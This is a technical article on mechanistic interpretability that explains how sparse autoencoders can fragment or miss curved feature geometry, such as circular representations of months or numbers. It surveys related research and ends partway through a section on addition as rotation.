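# When sparse dictionaries miss computation carried by the geometry between features

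## Sparse dictionaries, features and the shapes between them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes, and how, from the numbers inside it. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, a learned list of directions that lets a researcher describe the network's internal state as a handful of active features, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "error in code". This works well for concepts that are either present or absent. But dates, numbers, positions in a text and degrees of confidence take a range of values, and networks often lay those values out along a circle, a spiral or a curved sheet. Some calculations appear to consist of rotating one of these shapes or comparing two of them. A researcher may have a correct label for every point on such a curve and still not see from the dictionary that the points form a curve, or that the network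 rotates it.

### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation. In transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, researchers mostly study the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum. It starts as a vector that stands for the token, and each layer reads it through a linear map and adds its output. In large models the vector can have tens of thousands of entries. No single entry has a special meaning, because rotating the whole space and the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically.

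So researchers look for meaningful directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that a network represents concepts as directions whose scaled sum gives the activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the version that most later work cites. In this version, the activation is $f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. Only the way features combine into the activation has to be linear. A feature's strength can still depend on the text in a complicated way, as it would for a feature that tracks whether a passage mentions a bridge.

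Researchers differ in how much they take the hypothesis to claim. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. It lists several counterexamples to the strong version, including circular representations of weekdays. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is one of the features that aren't directions.

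"Linear" is ambiguous too. Chris Olah, one of the hypothesis's originators, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had conflated two claims: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah cares mainly about the second claim, which allows curved features. On this account, a feature manifold is a continuous family of rays from the origin. Moving around the curve changes the feature's value (from Tuesday to Wednesday, for example), and moving outward along a ray makes it more intense. A curved feature therefore refutes the hypothesis only if the hypothesis requires features to be one-dimensional.

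A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. A language model probably needs far more than a thousand concepts. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a false reading of 0.31, the cosine of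 72 degrees, for each neighbour. A small negative bias before the ReLU removes this false reading, provided that few features are active at once.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo superposition by recovering the long list of features from the shorter vector. This problem generally has no unique answer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) stress in *Towards Monosemanticity* that it is solvable only because the features are sparse, meaning that most are inactive at any moment.

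Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the AI company Anthropic. The encoder gives each feature an activation,

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction against which the encoder measures the activation $\mathbf{x}$, and $b_i$ acts as a threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

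$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is an atom, the vector that feature $i$ contributes when it is active. ("Feature" here means the atom together with the inputs that switch it on.) Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\| .$$

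The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every atom to compensate. Some later designs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features. The loss has no term for where atoms lie relative to one another.

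The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

The term "sparse dictionary" covers SAEs and two common relatives, transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder, the subject of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), takes the input of one of the transformer's MLP sublayers (the blocks that process each token separately) and predicts that sublayer's output. A crosscoder learns one shared set of features for the activations of several layers.

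### Twelve months on a circle

In superposition, the angle between two features measures how much they interfere, so the best angle would be 90 degrees. For the months of the year, however, the angles between features can carry information.

Suppose that a network stores the months at equal steps around a circle, in a plane spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. Counting January as month 0, month $m$ sits at

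$$\mathbf{a}_m = \cos(30^\circ m)\,\mathbf{u} + \sin(30^\circ m)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

(This is an idealisation, but real language models do hold the months in a loop, as Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* recounts.) Suppose also that an SAE has learned one atom per month. The phrase "geometry between features" then refers to facts about the whole set of atoms that no single one of them contains:

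- The angles between atoms. January and February are 30 degrees apart, January and April are at right angles, and January and July point in opposite directions.
- The order in which features take over from one another. As a date moves through the year, the January feature fades while February's rises, and then March's.
- The curve that their sums trace. A date between two months comes out as a mixture of the two neighbouring atoms. If the two weights add up to one, the mixtures run along the straight line between the atoms, and the full year traces a twelve-sided polygon just inside the circle.

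The angles between atoms depend partly on the dictionary. An SAE that had only months to encode could do so with two atoms, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. Suppose the bias $\mathbf{b}$ is $-\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}$ and a date at angle $\theta$ has feature activations $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$, which a ReLU encoder can compute. The reconstruction is then exact at every angle, although the two atoms are at right angles and neither represents a particular month. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call a compact solution like this "subspace capture" and coverage by many local detectors "tiling". They also warn that atoms belonging to the same curve need not point in similar directions, so a table of angles alone may fail to reveal the curve.

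### Three ways to miss a shape

Saying that a dictionary misses a circle like this can mean any of three things, which call for different remedies.

The dictionary may lose the structure, leaving it in the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, where no feature represents it. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing, and a list of active features does not show what the missing part contained. A larger or better-trained dictionary might recover the structure.

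An SAE may preserve the structure but split it over many features. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well has to preserve their geometry, but it remains open whether it does so in a form anyone can use. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives an example from a language model in which a curve orders words by how well they rhyme with the ending "-ore", with "door" near one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the far end. Twenty-three SAE features together reconstruct that curve. Their automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", tokens starting with "Mor", geometry problems about the sides of triangles, and sentences in scientific papers where "we" introduces an experiment. None of the labels mentions rhyme. If this problem can be fixed, it would be by grouping the features correctly.

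A dictionary can label every feature correctly and still not show the operation that relates them. For example, when a network works out which month comes three months after November, a dictionary might correctly show "November" and "three" active in early layers and "February" active in a later one. One network could get from November to February by rotating the month's vector by a quarter circle, the same rotation that takes January to April. Another could have memorised 144 separate answers, one for each pairing of a month with an offset from one to twelve. Both could produce exactly the same feature list. Better reconstruction or better labels would not distinguish the two networks, so a researcher has to examine how the later activation depends on the earlier one.

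### Reading a quantity and changing it

Four techniques supply most of the evidence about such shapes.

A linear probe is a linear map that a researcher fits to predict a chosen quantity from activations. A good fit shows that the quantity can be read from the activations, but not that its values lie along one straight line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) predicted how many characters a line of text already contained with a linear probe that reached an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), although the counts lay on a curve that twisted through six dimensions.

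Subspace ablation zeroes the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The natural control is to ablate a random subspace of the same dimension. Even if ablating the chosen subspace clearly does more damage, some of that damage may come from removing unrelated features that share the subspace.

A mean-swap intervention subtracts the average activation for the current value and adds the average for another value, $\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{old}} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{new}}$. If the output changes to match the new value, the difference between the two averages controls the behaviour. The swap doesn't show whether the points between the averages represent anything in the model.

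An interchange intervention runs the model on a "base" input while replacing part of its activation with the same part from a "source" input. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) do this for a subspace by rotating the activation, swapping the chosen coordinates and rotating back. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps after which the model gives the output that a proposed algorithm predicts.

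In the months example, the base prompt might be "What month is three months after November?" and the source prompt "What month is three months after May?" If the exchanged subspace holds the starting month, the answer to the base prompt should change from February to August.

Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a model forms a representation, which probes test, and whether it uses that representation, which takes an intervention to establish. In both cases, failures are harder to interpret than successes. Their survey includes the example of a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested a nonlinear code, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" later reached 99%. A representation that looks curved or tangled may therefore be a linear one described in the wrong terms. Even with the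 right terms, a linear probe can fail, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a network can represent a feature linearly without the feature being linearly readable.

Interventions have the same weakness. Geiger and colleagues describe a two-unit network that computes logical "and". Exchanging the values of single units seemed to refute the obvious account of how the network works, but the same account passed every test once the axes were rotated by 20 degrees.

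### Why the positions of features need explaining

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is a clear early statement of the case that superposition leaves something out. The post acknowledges that many people had already had similar thoughts and that some had written about them. Its argument starts from a test of understanding. Someone who fully understands an activation space should be able to describe it, in concepts people grasp, well enough for another person to build a space that works the same way.

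Apollo Research argues that a copy of a model's activations built from a superposition account would be worse than the original, even if the account came from a perfect SAE with no reconstruction error and flawless labels. A believer in superposition would supply a list of perhaps 100 million features in plain words, plus the rule that each activation is a weighted sum of the relevant feature vectors, and would accept any nearly perpendicular arrangement of those vectors. (A more careful believer would also specify the correlations between features and treat everything else about the arrangement as random.) According to Apollo Research, the same features would fire on the same inputs in the copy, but the vectors would be in the wrong places, and a model could do less with them.

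Apollo Research considers it cheating to answer this by also supplying the atoms' coordinates, because nobody understands a giant table of numbers, and if such a table counted as an explanation, so would the network's own weights. That seems right as far as human understanding goes, but the information is still in the dictionary. The complaint is therefore about split structure or invisible operations, not lost structure.

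The post's main evidence is that days and months lie on their circles in calendar order. A list of sparse features doesn't predict this order, although it is unsurprising that the months resemble one another or share a plane. The post also reports that two-dimensional maps of feature vectors show rich neighbourhoods, where random placement would give a shapeless cloud, and that larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several related ones. It suggests there may be a streetlight effect, since circles are easy to plot in two dimensions and researchers already knew to look for them from earlier work on modular arithmetic. Less convenient shapes may be common but unnoticed.

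The calendar order is good evidence that positions carry information which labels omit. The maps are weaker evidence, because the correlations in the careful believer's account might explain why related features lie close together. Those correlations might also explain the circle. Goodfire notes that neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, and that a model trained to capture those regularities ends up with a cyclic arrangement.

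Apollo Research leaves open which of three forms a better theory would take. There may be only separate explanations for particular shapes, such as circles and tetrahedra. There may be a general account of how features arrange themselves, to add to superposition. Or a different theory may replace superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a side effect. The post illustrates this last possibility with an imagined space in which distance between sentences equals difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would sit close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about other boats. A clustering method would find "blue" and "boat" and look successful, although distance organises the space and the clusters only follow from it. A footnote cautions that the data contain far more structure than any model uses, and that a powerful enough method can find some of it in the activations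 even where the model doesn't use it. The caution applies to circles as much as to clusters.

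## How a sparse dictionary breaks up a curve

The two-atom version of the month circle relied on a bias that shifted the whole circle so that both activations could stay positive. A dictionary has only one bias for all its inputs, so an SAE that also encodes thousands of other concepts would have to keep both month atoms active on every text that mentions no month, just to cancel the shift. A usable solution leaves the month atoms off for those texts.

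### Four atoms can hold a circle

Four atoms are enough: $\mathbf{u}$, $-\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$, or plus and minus each axis. For a point at angle $\theta$, their activations are

$$\max(\cos\theta,0),\quad \max(-\cos\theta,0),\quad \max(\sin\theta,0),\quad \max(-\sin\theta,0).$$

A number and its negative can't both be positive, so at most two atoms are active, and their weighted sum is exactly $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{u}+\sin\theta\,\mathbf{v}$. A ReLU encoder with no threshold computes these activations. With January at angle zero, the feature for $\mathbf{u}$ fires from November to March and peaks in January, so an automatic labeller might label it "winter". It might label the feature for $\mathbf{v}$ "spring".

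The reconstruction is exact, but four atoms do not give the lowest training loss.

### More atoms, lower loss

Extra atoms on a circle can lower either the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty in the SAE loss. Suppose $n$ unit-length atoms are evenly spaced around a unit circle, and the encoder can produce the best activations.

If only one atom may be active per point, the best choice is the nearest one, at some angle $\varphi$ between $-\pi/n$ and $\pi/n$. The closest multiple of that atom has activation $\cos\varphi$ and misses the point by $\sin\varphi$. The mean squared error is therefore

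$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

If two atoms may be active, the two neighbours of a point rebuild it exactly, and only the sparsity cost is left. Let $\delta=2\pi/n$ be the angle between neighbours and $\varphi$ now the angle from the first of them. The two activations are $\sin(\delta-\varphi)/\sin\delta$ and $\sin\varphi/\sin\delta$. Their sum, the L1 cost, simplifies to $\cos(\varphi-\delta/2)/\cos(\delta/2)$, and its average over the gap is

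$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

| Atoms on the circle | Mean squared error with one active atom | Mean L1 cost of exact reconstruction with two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.013 |

The L1 cost can't fall below 1, because atoms of length 1 with weights adding up to less than 1 can't produce a vector of length 1. For large $n$, the squared error and the excess over this floor both approach $\pi^2/3n^2$, so each doubling of the atoms cuts them to about a quarter. There is always something to gain, but at 16 atoms not much is left. (The two-atom solution with the bias costs 2 on average, so an L1 penalty works against it too.)

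TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero, with no L1 penalty. If two atoms can be active at once for the circle, only four atoms are needed to reconstruct it perfectly. But the limit of $k$ applies to the whole activation, so using a second atom for the month leaves one fewer for everything else in the text. This again favours many atoms for the circle, with one active at a time.

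*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends the L1 argument to data of any shape. If two different atoms are active on a point, a single new atom aimed straight at the point can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty. With enough atoms, an optimal dictionary can therefore have one for every ray of data, where a ray is a straight line outwards from the bias. A concept that varies only in strength fills one ray and needs one atom. On a circle centred on the bias, every point lies on its own ray, so the circle can be split among ever more atoms. Points very close to the bias get no atom, because activating one would increase the L1 penalty by more than it reduced the reconstruction error. A small enough circle would therefore stay entirely in the reconstruction error.

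These results describe an ideal dictionary, and a trained SAE may fall short of it. Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 small against a condition that any optimal pair of features must satisfy. He found no violations among 3,700 active features. Suboptimal pairs can satisfy the condition too, so this is only mild evidence that trained SAEs come close to the ideal.

### What an encoder can single out

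Real encoders can't produce arbitrary activations. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE design therefore builds in a particular assumption about the geometry of concepts, and misses concepts that don't fit it. For a feature to respond to one concept and nothing else, the region of activation space where the feature is active has to match the region the concept occupies.

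In a ReLU SAE or a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each feature, a feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Both designs assume that such a boundary can separate each concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ features with the largest pre-activations are active on a given input, so each feature is active in a set of wedges around the origin. This design assumes that concepts differ in angle and, because $k$ is the same for every input, that they all have the same number of dimensions.

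Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters close to the origin and others further out. They scored features by F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one that no straight line could separate from the others. In 128 dimensions, they used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions each. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. They saw similar failures in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in an image model, and designed an alternative encoder, SpaDE, to avoid them. The concepts in all these tests were mutually exclusive, whereas a language model's activation represents many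 concepts at once, so how much the mismatch matters there is less clear.

A straight line can cut any arc off a circle of fixed radius, so ReLU features can tile such a circle. Tiling is harder when the radius varies, as it does if a concept can be more or less intense. A ReLU feature that fires within 22.5 degrees of January at radius 1 has its boundary 0.924 from the centre. At radius 2 it fires within 62 degrees of January, and below radius 0.924 it never fires. A TopK encoder with no biases avoids this problem because scaling the input doesn't change which activations are largest.

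### Common curves against rare features

Spending 16 atoms on the months is harmless unless those atoms had something better to do. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask when it does harm. They assume that each atom serves one feature of the data and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

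$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of atoms it gets, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains on it. For an ordinary on-or-off feature, the first atom brings the whole gain and further atoms bring nothing. A dictionary with $N$ atoms therefore learns the $N$ most common features. For a manifold, $L_i$ may keep falling slowly as atoms are added, and a twentieth atom on a very common manifold can then be worth more than a first atom on a rare feature.

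In the model, feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and its loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of atoms assigned to it. In the best allocation, adding an atom to any feature reduces the total loss by the same amount, which gives $n_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the total number of atoms, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common manifolds take a fixed share of all atoms, and the number of features learned grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. A single manifold whose loss falls slowly can be enough to keep this number low. In one simulation, the most common feature was such a manifold and all others were on-or-off, and an SAE with 100 million atoms learned only 3 million features.

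Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether this happens in practice. The gains from tiling a circle run out after a few dozen atoms, so months and weekdays are unlikely to cause the problem. Higher-dimensional spheres are worse. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the measured $\beta$ was only about 0.05, and the spheres could absorb at least 10,000 atoms. The other exponent, $\alpha$, is harder to estimate. Michaud and colleagues measured how fast firing rates decline in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. They interpreted the slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This appears to be a mistake, because the slope in their own formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ negative and puts those SAEs in the harmless regime. In any case, the firing rates of SAE features are a poor guide to how often the underlying concepts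 occur. A more speculative estimate, based on the scaling laws of language models, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

They are optimistic mainly because the problem disappeared when they let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, which they consider more realistic. The loss then stopped falling at about two atoms per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis, as in the four-atom circle. This may be because the encoder's flat boundary can't pick out the same arc at every radius. If so, the result is reassuring for the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs they tested but might not extend to TopK SAEs.

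Michaud and colleagues also looked directly for crowded atoms. If many atoms tiled one low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring atoms should be nearly parallel, but few were in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 atoms with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. Many of the atoms that did fire responded to single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether these atoms are left over from an abandoned tiling.

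SAEs also miss rare features for reasons unrelated to curves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data whose features were ordinary directions that occurred at different frequencies. The best design recovered 43% of the true features, and the others recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so a missing rare feature is not evidence that a manifold is using the atoms that would have represented it.

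### Capture, shattering and dilution

Michaud and colleagues count atoms per manifold. Bhalla and colleagues ask how those atoms share the work. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{f}_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on this input, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $\mathbf{f}_i$ places that position in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues offer the model as a setting for exact results, without claiming that real networks satisfy it.

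A manifold has two dimensions that are easy to confuse. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, since a single angle gives the position, but it takes a plane to hold it, so its embedding dimension $k$ is 2. A helix also has one intrinsic dimension and needs three to hold it. The embedding dimension is the one that matters for these definitions:

- An SAE captures a manifold to precision $\varepsilon$ if a fixed group of at most $k$ atoms rebuilds every point on it with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.
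- It shatters the manifold if different stretches activate almost entirely different atoms. This is the purest form of tiling.
- It dilutes the manifold if the active atoms overlap a good deal from one stretch to the next, but no group of $k$ or fewer accounts for the whole.

Their subspace recovery theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose that the dictionary contains $k$ atoms that span exactly the subspace holding the manifold, and that the SAE's error on the manifold is at most $\lambda$. Suppose also that the dictionary is incoherent, meaning that the cosine between any two atoms has a size of at most $\mu$, with

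$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

If the dictionary contains the right $k$ atoms and meets an incoherence condition, an idealised sparse encoder captures the manifold to a precision proportional to $\lambda$. The incoherence condition prevents other atoms from standing in for the right ones. For a circle, $\mu$ must be below 1/3, so all atoms must be more than about 70 degrees apart. Twelve month atoms spaced 30 degrees apart are far too close together. The theorem also assumes that training has produced the right $k$ atoms, and the circle calculation gives a reason to doubt that it will.

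Another problem is that the proof allows negative coefficients, but SAE activations can't be negative. Two atoms can reach every point of a plane if negative coefficients are allowed, but otherwise they reach only the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three atoms in the plane. Among any three lines in a plane, some two are at most 60 degrees apart, so $\mu$ is at least 1/2. The four-atom solution has opposite pairs, which give $\mu=1$. Read strictly, the theorem therefore never applies to a real SAE and a circle around the origin, unless a bias shifts the circle into the wedge between two atoms. The four-atom solution also fails the definition of capture, which allows only two atoms. It seems fairer to allow up to $2k$ atoms, one for each direction along each axis.

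### What trained SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on synthetic data with known manifolds, varying the number of active atoms from 3 to 25. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed these 48 manifolds at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of points from four of the manifolds, plus a little noise. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they picked the few atoms that best spanned the manifold's subspace and measured how much of the manifold the SAE could rebuild with those atoms alone.

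Capture was best at about four active atoms. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared atoms and each manifold was shattered. With many more, several redundant atoms fired on each point, causing dilution. A peak at four is a little odd, because exact reconstruction of four manifolds with an average embedding dimension of about 2.6 should need around ten active atoms. Even the best SAEs therefore probably captured the shapes only roughly. The test was also easy in one respect, because the embedding dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to about 126, so 128 dimensions had roughly enough room for them all, and 512 atoms would have been enough to cover both directions of every axis twice. SAEs with plenty of room still moved into dilution as the cap on active atoms rose.

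For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The types were a standard L1 design, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which shares the cap across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which arranges features in nested groups). Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. To trace the manifolds, they ran the model on sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as "They are {age} years old." Other sets varied temperatures, years, times of the week and colours.

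None of this produced compact capture. Averaged over manifolds and SAE types, the variance explained kept rising as atoms were added and levelled off only when their number was well above the embedding dimension. Each feature fired on a limited stretch of the curve that overlapped with others, and together the features rebuilt the curve in roughly straight pieces. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from the temperature curve, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a feature about extreme heat fires at the other.

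The results for years were less tidy, with most SAEs learning some features for the decade and others for the last digit, which fired once every ten years. This counts as dilution, but decade and digit are a sensible way to describe a year, and a reader might prefer them to a position on a helix. Some of the extra features may also have encoded other things that changed with the year, such as the identity of the tokens. The finding that no compact group of features captures the curve seems solid, at least for this layer. Whether this fragmentation is a defect depends on how the model uses the curve, which reconstruction scores can't show.

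### Unstable dictionaries and weak steering

Fragmentation could explain two common complaints about SAEs. One is that retraining gives different features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same when only the random seed changes. This is expected on a circle, because rotating all 16 atoms by 10 degrees gives a different set of features with exactly the same loss.

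Bhalla and colleagues found some support for this when they compared their SAEs. The atoms matched poorly, and so did their activations on random text. But on points from a single manifold, the activations matched well, even though the features differed. Gurnee and colleagues likewise found that dictionaries of different sizes tile the character-count curve in much the same way.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 96 TopK SAEs that were trained on one layer of GPT-2 and differed only in their seeds. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but one group reappeared in almost none. The atoms in this group still spanned a similar subspace each time, as they would if every run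 divided the same region differently.

That fits the geometric account only loosely. The shared subspace had an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole activation space, whereas a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. The unstable features also responded mostly to word fragments, capitals and punctuation rather than to dates or quantities, and removing them only slightly worsened the model's predictions. Curved manifolds probably explain some of the instability, but perhaps not most of it.

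Instability can arise even on a straight line. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs rebuild the same line with zero error. The proof tilts two atoms away from the line by equal angles in opposite directions, so that their sideways parts cancel. Two dictionaries that tilt their atoms steeply in different planes can have almost unrelated atoms and still rebuild the same line. An L1 penalty would discourage steep tilts, because they require large activations, but TopK SAEs have no such penalty.

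The other complaint is that steering with a single feature often works badly. To steer, a researcher adds a multiple of one atom to the activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If the researcher adds the January atom to the point for July on the month circle, the vector shrinks to zero at strength 1, where it represents no month, and reaches January only at strength 2. From April, the vector at strength 1 points midway between April and January and is 1.41 times too long, and no finite strength brings it exactly to January. In a text with no month, the same atom moves the activation straight to January. Steering would therefore work in some contexts and fail in others.

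Bhalla and colleagues suggest that single-feature steering fails because changing one feature pushes the activation off the manifold. When they moved Llama's activations step by step between the average positions of neighbouring values, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. That experiment did not include single-feature steering for comparison, so it shows that following the curve works, but not that leaving the curve causes single-feature steering to fail.

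### What stays in the reconstruction error

So far the dictionary has kept the curve, though in pieces. Other structure never gets into the dictionary, and researchers call it "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector from the original activation. They call the part that the map predicts linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. An SAE that only lacks some ordinary features it hasn't learned yet should leave mostly linear error.

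The map predicted about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same number of active features left less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. When Engels and colleagues kept the atoms and searched for better activations than the encoder's, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5% and the nonlinear part barely changed. They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions, since leaving it out raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

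Some of the linear error arises because the dictionary is too small to include every feature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left less error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear, which suggests that the general-purpose SAEs missed ordinary features of the clinical domain.

Engels and colleagues cautiously suggest that the nonlinear error may contain nonlinear transformations of linear features. It could also consist of curves that the dictionary failed to represent, and the circle gives a way to test this. With one active atom per point, a linear map can predict only 18% of the error vector for four atoms, 5% for eight and about 1% for sixteen. (For a point at angle $\varphi$ from its atom, the error has a component of $\sin^2\varphi$ along the point itself, and by symmetry a linear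 map can use only the average of that component.) A tiled circle therefore leaves almost purely nonlinear error, but that error falls to about a quarter with each doubling of the atoms, whereas the error that Engels and colleagues measured stayed roughly constant over a wide range of dictionary sizes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the more general point that a curved representation can require more atoms, but curvature alone does not set a minimum error. Curves could still produce the constant part if wider SAEs used their extra atoms elsewhere, or if the manifolds had so many dimensions that adding atoms to tile them barely reduced the error.

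## Addition as rotation: numbers on circles and helices

How the network uses a circle determines whether it matters that a dictionary cuts the circle into pieces. The best-studied case is addition.

### Adding angles

A Fourier feature with period $T$ represents the number $n$ as a point on a circle at an angle of $360^\circ n/T$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Numbers that differ by a multiple of $T$ fall on the same point, so the circle records only the remainder after division by $T$.

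Adding a number then means turning by its angle. On a clock face, where $T$ is 12, the number 8 sits at 240 degrees and 6 sits at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 2 sits at 60 degrees, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

A network holds coordinates, so it has to get from the coordinates of 8 and 6 to those of 2. The addition formulas do this:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
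$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The coordinates of 8 are $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and those of 6 are $(-1,0)$. The new cosine is $(-\tfrac12)(-1)-(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})(0)=\tfrac12$, and the new sine is $(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})(-1)+(-\tfrac12)(0)=\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}$, which gives the point at 60 degrees.

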